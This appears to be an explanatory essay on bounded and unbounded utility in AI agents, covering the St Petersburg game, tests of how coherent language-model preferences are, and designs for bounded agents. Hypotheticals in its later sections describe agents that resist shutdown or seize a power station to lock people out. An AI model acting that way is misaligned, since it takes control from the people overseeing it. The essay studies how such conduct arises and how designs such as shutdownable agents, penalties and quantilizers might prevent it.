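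A computer can't store arbitrarily large numbers, so an agent that stored its utilities as numbers would have a highest possible utility. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, that limit would be about 2¹²⁸, and the St Petersburg game would be worth about 129 to the agent. But an agent can pursue a goal without storing a utility for every outcome. For example, a language model might try to save as many lives as possible, and no number in its memory limits how many it would try to save.

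### Models of the world with finitely many outcomes

A language model can face a gamble with infinitely many outcomes even if a fixed limit on text length means it can read and write only finitely many texts. The outcomes are ways the world could turn out, not texts. A single sentence can describe the St Petersburg game, and an agent that can reason about that sentence has infinitely many outcomes to consider, even if it doesn't list them.

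An agent's world model can also have infinitely many states without difficulty. One of Van Roy's examples is a queue, where each length is a separate state and the reward is minus the number of people waiting. That reward has no lower limit, but if the server handles people faster than they arrive, longer queues become unlikely quickly enough that the average length is finite.

A reader of Christiano's posts proposed that an agent should believe in only finitely many outcomes at any time, even if infinitely many are possible. This would block the proofs, because they all use a gamble with infinitely many outcomes. Another reader asked how this would work for distances, which can take infinitely many values. The first reader answered that computers already round distances to finite precision with few problems. The other replied that the exact distance would probably fall between the rounded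 values, so an agent that later became able to tell the difference would have to accept a distance it had given zero probability.

This hardly matters for distances, because nearby values are almost interchangeable. It matters more for the number of future lives, because the agent may leave out the possibilities with the highest stakes. Christiano also found the proposal hard to apply to himself, since he could keep listing ways the universe might be forever.

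### The ticket trade with a limit

When the number of flips has no limit, Lin pays for a trip to swap her ticket and then refuses to swap, whatever she learns. Suppose instead that both tickets are for games that stop after 30 flips and pay nothing if heads hasn't appeared. The highest prize is 2³⁰ dollars, about $1 billion, and each unplayed ticket is worth $30 to Lin. The owner of B offers Lin B plus $1 for A.

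If B turns out to have paid $16, swapping would bring Lin $17, so she keeps A. If B has paid $32, she gets $33 and swaps. The chance that B has paid $32 or more is almost exactly 1/16. For heads on flip n, the swap gains her 2ⁿ + 1 − 30 dollars, with probability 1/2ⁿ. Adding this up over flips 5 to 30 gives

26 − 29 × 1/16 ≈ 24.2.

Being able to see B's result before deciding is therefore worth about $24.20 to Lin, compared with keeping A. Swapping without looking would gain her only $1. The limit makes information valuable to her again, whereas without it she would pay to commit herself before learning anything.

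If the trip costs less than $24.20, Lin goes. She will probably come home with A and have wasted her fare, but she might come home with at least $33. Her plan is no longer certain to leave her worse off than staying at home, and on average it leaves her better off.

| Longest possible game | 30 flips | 1,000 flips | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an unplayed ticket | $30 | $1,000 | More than any finite sum |
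| Lin swaps if B has paid at least | $32 | $1,024 | Never swaps |
| Chance that she swaps | 1 in 16 | 1 in 512 | 0 |
| Value of looking first | $24.20 | $989 | 0 |

As the limit rises, a wasted trip becomes more likely, but the rare successful trips become more valuable. A wasted trip is certain only when there is no limit.

### What training can select against

Nobody with limited funds can honestly sell Lin an unlimited ticket. Even a seller with 2⁵⁰ dollars, more than a quadrillion, could cover a game of at most 50 flips, which is worth $50. Lin refuses to pay more than the value of looking at B, and a seller who charges less loses money on average. A seller could lie about having unlimited funds, but agents with bounded utility can lose money to liars too.

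If no prize can exceed 2⁵⁰ dollars, Lin always makes the same choices as an agent that values money in the same way up to that amount and doesn't care about any further money. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. By contrast, anyone with three slices of pizza can take money from the pizza diner. The argument that training and competition remove exploitable preferences therefore gives no reason to expect a trained agent's utility to be bounded.

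Training can also push agents away from long shots because the rare wins may never occur during training. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of utility for a one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion units, an expected gain of 9. If it accepts a million times during training, there is a 99.9% chance that it never wins, and accepting will then look like a mistake. But an agent whose utility is capped at a trillion would have almost the same reason to accept as an agent with no cap, so learning to refuse isn't evidence of bounded utility.

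An agent can do great harm without facing an infinite gamble, and large finite stakes can be just as difficult for a designer as infinite ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect reward will do worse than one that acts without information, unless the reward was specified in astronomical detail. It also shows that, with finitely many policies and outcomes, limiting the agent's capabilities can prevent this.

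### Christiano's replies

Christiano thinks an agent can have a problem with infinite gambles even if nobody ever offers it one. If it gives any positive probability to a St Petersburg game, every option may have infinite expected utility. This is a serious problem for an agent that weighs every possibility it can't rule out. Finite training doesn't directly teach an agent to do this, because possibilities that never affected its rewards couldn't shape its behaviour. But an agent that explicitly calculates expected utilities before it acts could still run into the problem.

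He also doubts that we can avoid infinite gambles by assuming that each decision has finitely many outcomes. If he might face infinitely many decisions, then his parents faced a gamble over all their outcomes when they decided how to raise him. Similarly, each of an AI agent's tasks may have finitely many results, but a developer deciding whether to release the agent has to consider every task that anyone might give it. A limit on the number and length of those tasks makes this gamble finite only if it also covers everything that the agent's actions might lead to.

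Even a limit on the number of possible lives wouldn't have fixed the estimates that first turned Christiano against unbounded utility, such as the value of faster technological progress, because a small chance of reaching the limit could still determine the result. Similarly, more than four-fifths of the capped ticket's $30 expected value comes from prizes of $64 or more, which Lin has only a 1 in 32 chance of winning.

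### Whether the universe is finite enough

A reader of Christiano's first post gave a physical argument that there are only finitely many outcomes. There may be a limit to how much information a region of space can hold, and we can affect only a limited region before the universe runs down. Multiplying the maximum density of information by the volume of space and time we can still affect gives a finite number of bits, which can describe only finitely many histories. One of those histories must be the best, so any utility function over them is bounded, even one that counts happy lives.

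Even an enormous ceiling on the prizes gives the St Petersburg game a finite expected value. If the universe had room for 10¹²⁰ happy lives, the prizes would reach the ceiling after about 400 doublings, so an agent that valued lives in proportion to their number would consider the game worth about 400 lives.

If the physics is right, the world can offer only finitely many outcomes. An agent that is completely certain of this physics never has to consider an infinite gamble. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a universe without such a limit, it has to consider infinitely many outcomes, and its expected utilities converge only if it assigns low enough probabilities to the outcomes with the largest utilities.

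## What tests show about the preferences of trained models

An agent's utility can be bounded or unbounded only if its preferences are consistent enough to fit a utility function. According to the coherence argument, capable agents will have such preferences. Since 2025, researchers have tested this prediction on large language models, mostly by asking them many thousands of times to choose between two outcomes.

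### How Utility Engineering measured utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the largest claim for coherence, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 language models. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question ten times and repeated it with the two outcomes swapped. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they tested only some pairs, choosing those that seemed closely matched and outcomes that had come up least often.

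They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, if both variances are ½ and the means are 1 apart, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If the means are 2 apart, it does so 98% of the time.

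The sizes of these utilities come from how reliably a model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from choices between gambles. The two scales need not agree, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predict how models value gambles. They compared all the scores with each model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Property | How they scored it | Change in more capable models |
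|---|---|---|
| Fit to one utility function | Share of held-out choices that the fitted utilities predict | Rises |
| Completeness | Average confidence of the model's choices | Rises |
| Transitivity | Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | Falls, to below 1% in the largest models |
| Expected utility | Gap between a gamble's fitted utility and the average utility of its outcomes | Falls |
| Acting on utilities | Share of open-ended questions answered with the highest-utility option | Rises, to over 60% in the largest models |

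The expected-utility test treats a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, as an option with its own fitted utility. Some gambles left the probabilities unstated. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly equal to the average of its utilities for the individual candidates. On gambles of this kind, models with higher exam scores tended to have smaller errors (correlation −0.68). The results also held on choices that the researchers had not used to fit the utilities, which is harder to achieve than finding a function that fits a given set of answers.

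The completeness score is the weakest of the five. An agent that is indifferent between two options has complete preferences, but the score would penalize its low confidence. An agent with a preference gap may pick the same option every time and score highly. Detecting a gap would take a test like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg.

### Diminishing value without a ceiling

*Utility Engineering* also has the most direct evidence about large quantities. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different amounts of the same good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted the curve

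U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of N units. The curve often fitted very closely, though they dropped any good for which the average squared error exceeded 0.05. Each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, so the hundredth life adds much less than the second.

A logarithmic utility curve still grows without limit. Relative to a baseline of one life, 4 lives are twice as good as 2, 16 are twice as good as 4, and 256 are twice as good as 16. If the curve held for all quantities, the preferences would be unbounded, and Menger's point about faster-growing prizes would apply to them. But the researchers fitted the curve only to the quantities they asked about, and the fit gives no reason to trust it far beyond them.

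They also used the curves to calculate exchange rates. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, one Japanese life appeared to be worth about ten American lives. This finding drew the first major criticism.

### Forced answers and the order of options

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal values arose because the model had no neutral answer to choose. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries from the original test on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a "No preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored the same.

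This makes the exchange rates look much less like settled values. But Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. The model may also have learned to choose neutral answers to avoid offence. A sharper test would use unequal numbers, such as a choice between saving two Americans and saving one Japanese person. A model that values all lives equally should save the two Americans, but one with the reported exchange rate should not.

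The order of the options also affects models' answers. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the way a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders counts it as choosing each outcome half the time. This averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports their interpretation, but a preference gap would produce the same fifty-fifty split.

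The evidence is mixed on how much wording affects models' stated preferences. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from opinion surveys and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of text, often changed the responses by more than countries typically differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels, and long stretches of unrelated computer code. Both findings can be true, because an overall ranking that places an asteroid strike far below a kayak will barely change even if many choices between options of similar utility do.

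*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for economic choices. When a model must answer with a single token, the probability that it picks an option depends on the option's internal score, through the same formula economists use for a person with noisy utilities. So a model always has something like a utility for each option on a given menu, but its preferences are consistent only if those scores stay the same when irrelevant features of the menu change. The July 2026 study found a clear difference between how coherent models are about economic content and how well they ignore such features.

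### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, retested the claim that more capable models have more coherent preferences. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another model. They asked each model to compare every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per comparison, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model.

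If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome. The main score is the share of ladders, each set against one statement, on which the model never chose a higher step less often than a lower one. The 16 model configurations averaged 59.5%:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
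| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model scored lower than the middle one in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning before answering raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5's. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom.

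When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher, better one 97.3% of the time. So the failures occur when a model compares the steps with something else.

The test is strict, however. A model fails if it chooses step 4 in 50% of trials and step 5 in 48%. To be open to a money pump, it would have to prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the statement, and the statement to step 5. A two-point drop far from the 50% mark doesn't produce that cycle. But Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose one side nearly every time, which suggests that many of the reversals were large. Their results count against a steady rise in coherence among recent models, but they don't measure how often someone could exploit these models.

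### Cycles and mixed rankings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young looked for cycles that random noise can't explain. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, with 50 items in each: judging which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording, order and labels.

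If choices come from a single ranking with independent noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. For example, if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C only 70% of the time, no such ranking fits, even though there is no cycle. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than a single noisy ranking could produce, and the result held when they fixed the wording and order.

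Some of the violations were full cycles. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that different answers may come from different rankings. The company board described earlier had cyclic preferences for the same reason, even though each member was consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. Predicting choices about the runaway car took the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B.

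Several models' answers to factual questions about cities and isotopes also took more than one ranking to describe. A mixture of rankings therefore doesn't necessarily represent competing values, and could partly reflect different ways of guessing.

These results seem to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, which found cycles less than 1% of the time. One possible reason is that Chawla and colleagues used models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest ones in the earlier study. Their items were also more alike, and similar options are easier to rank inconsistently than very different ones. Neither study offered a model a series of trades, so neither shows whether a model with cyclic preferences would keep paying to trade around the cycle or would detect it.

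### Gambles and the St Petersburg game

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, with prizes in dollars. They ran each question 10 times at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and 30 times at temperature 0.7, which allows more variation. They used each model's median bid.

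| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a finite bid for the full game | 25 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Median bid for the full game | $20 | $10 |
| Models that bid the expected value, $21, for a game cut off at 20 tosses | 25 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

Finite bids are not evidence of bounded utility, because an agent with unbounded utility can make them too. For example, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would pay about $10.95 for the full game if it had $1,000 and about $20.88 if it had $1 million. Both amounts are close to the medians.

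The full game always pays at least as much as the shortened one, so by statewise dominance nobody should pay more for the shortened game. Yet the counts imply that at temperature 0.7 at least 11 models bid $10 or less for the full game and $21 for the shortened one. No utility function, bounded or unbounded, produces both bids. These models seem to have given a cautious, human-sounding answer when the expected value was infinite and calculated it when it was finite.

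This evidence is limited because the models answered the two questions separately, usually without reasoning first, and no money changed hands. A model that saw both games side by side might well value the full game more. Telling models to imagine being human left 73 of 112 response patterns unchanged.

Other studies disagree about whether models have a stable attitude to risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct among gambles with three outcomes. The choices fit neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, the leading psychological account of human choices under risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separated a model's assessment of risk from its decisions and found consistent attitudes in some models.

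Models are also inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for each of two items, and what payment would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The payment should equal the difference between the two prices, but the researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. This inconsistency matters for agents that act on a user's behalf, though it isn't evidence about the agents' own goals.

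### Stated preferences, behaviour and errors

A model's stated preferences could be consistent but have little effect on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the *Utility Engineering* procedure with seven models and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. But when the researchers used these utilities in behavioural experiments, they found a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, cites earlier work that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

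Another approach is to look at how models fail. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake, and variance, the tendency to make different mistakes on different attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

The January 2026 paper divides a model's error into bias and variance, and calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that switches between wrong answers also has variance. If capable agents pursue the wrong goal consistently, their errors should be mostly bias. In a synthetic test, however, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

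This result is compatible with the rise in coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Suppose squared bias falls from 9 to 1 as a model grows, while variance falls from 3 to 1. The model has become more consistent, but variance's share of its error has risen from 25% to 50%. The result suggests that the remaining mistakes of larger models may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a mistaken goal.

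### Training agents to lack some preferences

If training always pushed agents towards complete preferences, it should be hard to train an agent whose preferences have deliberate gaps. Thornley and his co-authors have tried to train such agents, as part of his proposal for agents that let people shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains the motivation. Thornley had earlier derived from six assumptions that agents act on their preferences between the gambles their actions would lead to. This would plausibly give many agents, like Omohundro's chess robot, a reason to prevent shutdown.

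The proposal is to give an agent preferences only between runs of the same length. A robot that collects coins until it is switched off should prefer a short run with three coins to a short run with one, but have no preference between either of these and a long run. The egg owner's preferences have the same structure, with the egg as the three-coin run, the egg less a dollar as the one-coin run, and the album as the long run.

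To train this, the researchers reduce an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Suppose an agent completes ten runs, each initially worth 1, and its reward for a length falls by 10% each time it repeats that length. An agent that always chooses the longer run collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or about 6.5 in total. One that chooses each length five times collects about 8.2. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs can do almost as well by choosing at random, which earns about 8.0 on average.

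Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The agents learned to pursue their goal well within each length and to choose between lengths at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (April 2026) extended the method to agents with neural networks and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

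*Towards Shutdownable Agents* was updated on 7 October 2026 to report that the order of the options had partly caused some of the earlier language-model results. The researchers reran the experiments with bigger models, randomized the order and let the models reason before answering. In situations not seen in training, four language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters still chose at random between trajectory lengths and pursued their goals effectively. Other agents, trained by two standard reinforcement learning methods, were 11% and 17% more effective in unfamiliar situations than agents trained on an ordinary reward.

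In these tests, the agents had preference gaps without being less effective. But the gaps appeared because the researchers rewarded random choices between lengths, so the experiments show that training can produce incomplete preferences, not whether ordinary training does. An agent that was indifferent between lengths would also choose at random, so the important check is whether the agents still do so when one length offers slightly more.

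### What no finite test can show

Suppose a future model passed every consistency test. Its choices could still not reveal whether its utility had a ceiling. We saw this earlier with two agents whose training never involved more than a thousand dollars, and it holds in general, because any finite set of choices between finite gambles fits both kinds of utility function:

- If an unbounded utility function fits the choices, find the best and worst outcomes in any of the questions. Cap every utility above the best and raise every utility below the worst to that level. The new function is bounded, and it gives the same answer to every question.
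- If a bounded function fits the choices, take an endless list of outcomes that no question mentioned and give them utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The new function is unbounded, and it also gives the same answers.

A model's choice between the St Petersburg game and $1 million for certain doesn't show whether its utility is bounded. If it takes the game, its utility could rise linearly without limit, but it could also rise linearly up to 2^1,000,000 dollars and then stop, which makes the game worth $1,000,001. If it takes the million, its utility could be bounded, but it could also be logarithmic, which has no upper limit.

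Noise widens the range of possible functions further, because a fitted curve only has to come close to the data. The logarithmic curve in *Utility Engineering* would fit exactly as well if it went flat beyond the largest quantity in the questions. Anyone who extends the curve to enormous numbers is assuming a shape that the answers can't confirm.

Three choices are enough to find a cycle in a model's preferences, and two bids were enough to show that some models valued the shortened St Petersburg game above the full one. Testers can also measure how much a model's choices respond to stakes within a given range. If a model is indifferent between saving a million lives and saving a billion, its utility is flat between those numbers, whatever its shape outside that range. For a developer, the model's behavior within that range matters more than whether its utility has an upper bound it may never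 reach.

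## What a bounded utility function would and would not fix in a designed agent

Developers don't write utility functions for language models, but they could write one for an agent that calculates expected utilities before it acts, and they could give it a ceiling. Suppose the agent's job is to save lives, and for now only the lives it might save count. Let its utility for saving N lives be

U(N) = 1 − e^(−N/K),

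where K is a number the designer chooses. With K at 10¹⁰, or ten billion, utility rises towards 1 as follows:

| Lives saved | 1 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.0001 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 0.99995 |

The agent values a billion lives about 950 times as much as a million, so up to about a billion lives it chooses much like an agent that simply counts lives.

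### How the ceiling limits long shots

No prize has a utility above 1, so a chance p of any prize, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility below p. Saving n lives for certain is worth that much when 1 − e^(−n/K) = p, which for small p means that n is about p × K. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is therefore worth at most about 10,000 sure lives. The limit depends on K:

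| Chance of the prize | K = 10⁸ | K = 10¹⁰ | K = 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |

Any finite K fixes the inconsistencies. With K at 10¹⁰, a St Petersburg ticket that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on lives is worth about 33 sure lives, so the agent would never make Lin's mistake of refusing every possible result. But the designer can't use consistency to choose K. If K were 10⁴⁰, the agent would satisfy the same principles and still sacrifice everyone on Earth for a one in a trillion trillion chance of a large enough prize.

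The ceiling doesn't change how the agent ranks sure outcomes. U rises with every extra life, so the agent always prefers more lives to fewer. Designers can bound any unbounded utility function without changing this ranking. If outcomes can also get worse without limit, designers can replace each utility v with arctan v, which rises whenever v does but stays between about −1.57 and 1.57. The bound changes only the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that counts lives linearly prefers a half chance of saving 100 billion people to saving 10 billion for certain. The bounded agent prefers the certain 10 billion, because the utility of saving 10 billion (0.632) is more than half the utility of saving 100 billion (0.99995).

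### Choosing between recklessness and timidity

Beckstead and Thomas showed that any way of ranking gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. *Summary*, Francis's short account of their paper, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to help pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

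Suppose the devil makes his offers to the agent, with lives in place of years. The agent can save one person for certain, and each swap it accepts multiplies the number of people it could save by ten and the probability of success by 0.999.

- An agent that counts lives linearly accepts all 50,000 swaps and almost certainly saves nobody.
- The bounded agent, with K at 10¹⁰, accepts eleven swaps. It then has a 98.9% chance of saving 100 billion people, and it refuses the twelfth swap.
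- A non-transitive agent might accept every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could then charge it to go back to the start and repeat the process.

The bounded agent is timid because it would refuse the twelfth swap no matter how many lives were offered. That swap lowers the probability of success to 98.8%, so the agent's expected utility after it can't exceed 0.988, and the agent already has 0.989. Raising K a thousandfold would postpone the refusal by three swaps.

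Timidity appears only when the stakes are close to the ceiling, which is an advantage for a designer. An agent whose decisions never affect more than a few million people will always accept a tenfold increase in lives for a 0.1% drop in probability.

### Dependence on distant facts

The ceiling causes a different problem if the agent counts everyone who exists, as the agents in Christiano's examples do. A billion lives add 0.095 to utility if no one else exists, but only about 0.000004 if 100 billion other people already exist.

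This matters when the agent weighs lives against something else. Suppose the designer also assigns a utility of 0.01 to never telling a lie. In a nearly empty universe, the agent would lie to save a billion people. If it learned that 100 billion people live in distant galaxies, it would let the billion die to avoid lying, although the lie and the danger are the same. The agent would need to investigate distant galaxies before making an ordinary moral decision, and anyone who could deceive it about them could change its decision.

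The designer can avoid this by adding everything up before applying the ceiling. Here, 0.01 is worth about 100 million lives, so the designer could count honesty as 100 million extra lives in N. If B other people exist, the utility gained by saving n more is

U(B + n) − U(B) = e^(−B/K) × (1 − e^(−n/K)).

The other people shrink every gain by the same factor, so they don't affect which option is best. This is a special property of the exponential function. If the agent's utility were N/(N + K), as in the earlier money example, a one-in-a-million chance of an unlimited prize would be worth up to 10,000 lives for certain in an empty universe. If 100 billion other people existed, it would be worth up to 110,000.

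Even the exponential function works only if the number of other people is unrelated to what the agent's options achieve. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain no other people or 100 billion. One option saves 50,000 people in the first case, and another saves a billion people in the second. The agent chooses the first option, because saving 50,000 people adds 0.000005 to its utility when there are no others, while saving a billion adds 0.0000043 when there are 100 billion others. The agent acts mainly on the possibility that almost nobody else exists, because its choices affect its utility most in that case.

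### Snickers bars and Methuselah

Russell and Isaacs quote a well-known objection to bounded utility that the philosopher Vann McGee made in 1999. McGee argued that if a person's utility has a ceiling, there must be some date so distant that they should give up a thousand years of perfect happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today.

If we use the same function for happy years, with K at 10,000 years, and the bar adds a billionth to utility, then a thousand more years are worth less than the bar once the person already expects about 184,000 years. Russell and Isaacs find this preference weird, but they point out that the argument assumes the bar adds the same amount of utility however long the person lives. The agent that would not lie had the same problem, and the same solution works here. If the bar counts as one extra minute of happiness, added before the ceiling applies, the thousand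 years are always worth more.

This solution doesn't work for Arntzenius and colleagues' example of Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of enough extra years. If a dollar is worth an extra minute to him and his utility has this ceiling, then at any probability below about one in five billion, no number of extra years is worth a dollar. Russell and Isaacs find versions about saving large numbers of people from harm even more compelling. In these, a bounded agent would keep a dollar rather than spend it on a small enough chance of saving everyone who will ever live.

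Any bounded function has this consequence, although with a larger K it arises at smaller probabilities. Designers might accept it because nobody can reliably tell a one-in-five-billion chance from one a thousand times smaller. But that is a reason to doubt the agent's probabilities, not to think additional lives are worth less.

### Whether the utility function is up for grabs

McGee also argued against unbounded utility in the 1999 paper, claiming that anyone whose utility has no limit will accept a set of bets that loses for certain, like the endless list offered to Bill. *Trust in Bayes* restates the argument for agents whose utility is unbounded in human lives or in mathematical proofs.

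Yudkowsky replies in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He loves life without any upper limit. If a decision method causes someone with that value to lose, he says, they should replace the method and keep the value.

He supports this with a choice between two gambles. The first is an 80.0001% chance of living N years. The second is an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. He says he would never prefer the first, however large N is, and that his utility must therefore be unbounded.

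However, a bounded function fits this preference. Suppose living N years has utility 1 − e^(−N/K) and living forever has utility 2. The first option is always worth less than 0.81, and the second is worth about 1.6. If the utility of finite lives had no limit and living forever had any finite utility, a large enough N would make the first option better. So his example shows that he considers living forever far better than any finite life. To show that his utility is unbounded, he would need a preference involving only finite lives. For example, he might trade an 80.0001% chance of N years for an 80% chance of some longer life, whatever N is.

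Defenders of bounded utility agree that nobody should change their values just to fit a theory, but they say a designer can choose to program only consistent preferences and gives up little by doing so. The designer can put any outcome they favor at the top of a consistent ranking, so a consistent agent with enough power could bring about anything that another agent could. Critics worry that designers will pick the consistent values that are easiest to program rather than those closest to what people want, and that a powerful agent will magnify the difference.

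Inconsistent preferences can be programmed. A computer could easily run the company board's majority vote, which produces a cycle, and someone could program an agent to behave like Lin and pay for the trip to Long Beach. The defenders are right, more narrowly, that any program does something in every situation, and that no program can rank all infinite gambles, satisfy dominance and have unbounded utility at once. A designer who insists on unbounded utility therefore accepts that the agent will sometimes violate dominance or have no ranking to follow.

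### Bounded agents can still be extreme

A bound on an agent's utility doesn't limit what the agent will do to reach it. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of units it makes, up to a million, divided by a million. Under its ordinary plan, it makes all million units with probability 0.999 and otherwise makes none. If it also seizes the local power station and locks everyone out, nobody can interrupt it, and the probability rises to 0.9999. Its expected utility rises by the same amount, and its utility function doesn't penalize the seizure, so the agent seizes the power station.

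*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent told to make exactly a million paperclips might never be certain that it had counted correctly, and so might keep taking precautions. Eckersley thinks designers can probably avoid this easily, either by rounding the agent's estimated probability of success or by slightly penalizing the use of extra actions and resources.

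Rounding to two decimal places turns both 0.999 and 0.9999 into 1.00, so the agent no longer has a reason to seize the power station, but it also has no reason to leave it alone. Rounding also exaggerates some small improvements. If a seizure raises the probability from 0.994 to 0.996, the rounded figure rises from 0.99 to 1.00, five times the real gain.

A small penalty for seizing power works better, and the utility ceiling makes it more effective. When the ordinary plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, seizing power can't add more than 0.001 to expected utility, so a penalty of 0.001 is enough to prevent it. Without a ceiling, the agent could use that power to make a billion units, worth 1,000 on the same scale, and the penalty would make no difference. But if the bounded agent's ordinary plan succeeds only 90% of the time, seizing power adds almost 0.1, and the agent will do it despite the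 penalty. The designer also has to define the penalty so that it covers every kind of harm, which is much harder than choosing its size.

A ranked list of bounded utilities doesn't make an agent milder. An agent designed to put avoiding a catastrophe first and making units second would seize the power station to lower the chance of a catastrophe from one in a trillion to one in ten trillion, however much production it lost.

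Some designs limit how hard the agent searches for the best plan instead of bounding its utility. Eckersley cites Jessica Taylor's quantilizer from 2016, which picks at random from the better plans rather than always taking the best one. For example, an agent could consider the plans a human worker might come up with and choose randomly among the top 1%. If a worker would seize the power station one time in a million, the agent would do it at most one time in 10,000. This limit applies whether or not the agent's utility is bounded.

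### Ignoring tiny probabilities

*Bounding the Long Tail*, a recent preprint on AI design by Razdan, proposes a way to protect agents from offers like Pascal's mugging. Razdan warns that the person making such offers never has to deliver what they promise, and could take control of the agent by changing the promises to reverse any of its preferences.

Razdan mainly recommends that the agent ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold should be at least as high as the probability that the agent's reasoning has failed, such as through faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. Razdan suggests that this might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. He also recommends prior probabilities that account for dishonest offers and, as an optional second layer, a ceiling on utility.

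Razdan says that both the threshold and the ceiling block this kind of exploitation, but each works only partly. The most that a stranger could get the agent to sacrifice, in sure lives, is about:

| Chance that the promise is honest | Ceiling only, K = 10¹⁰ | Threshold only, 10⁻¹⁰ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | No limit | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | No limit | 10 |
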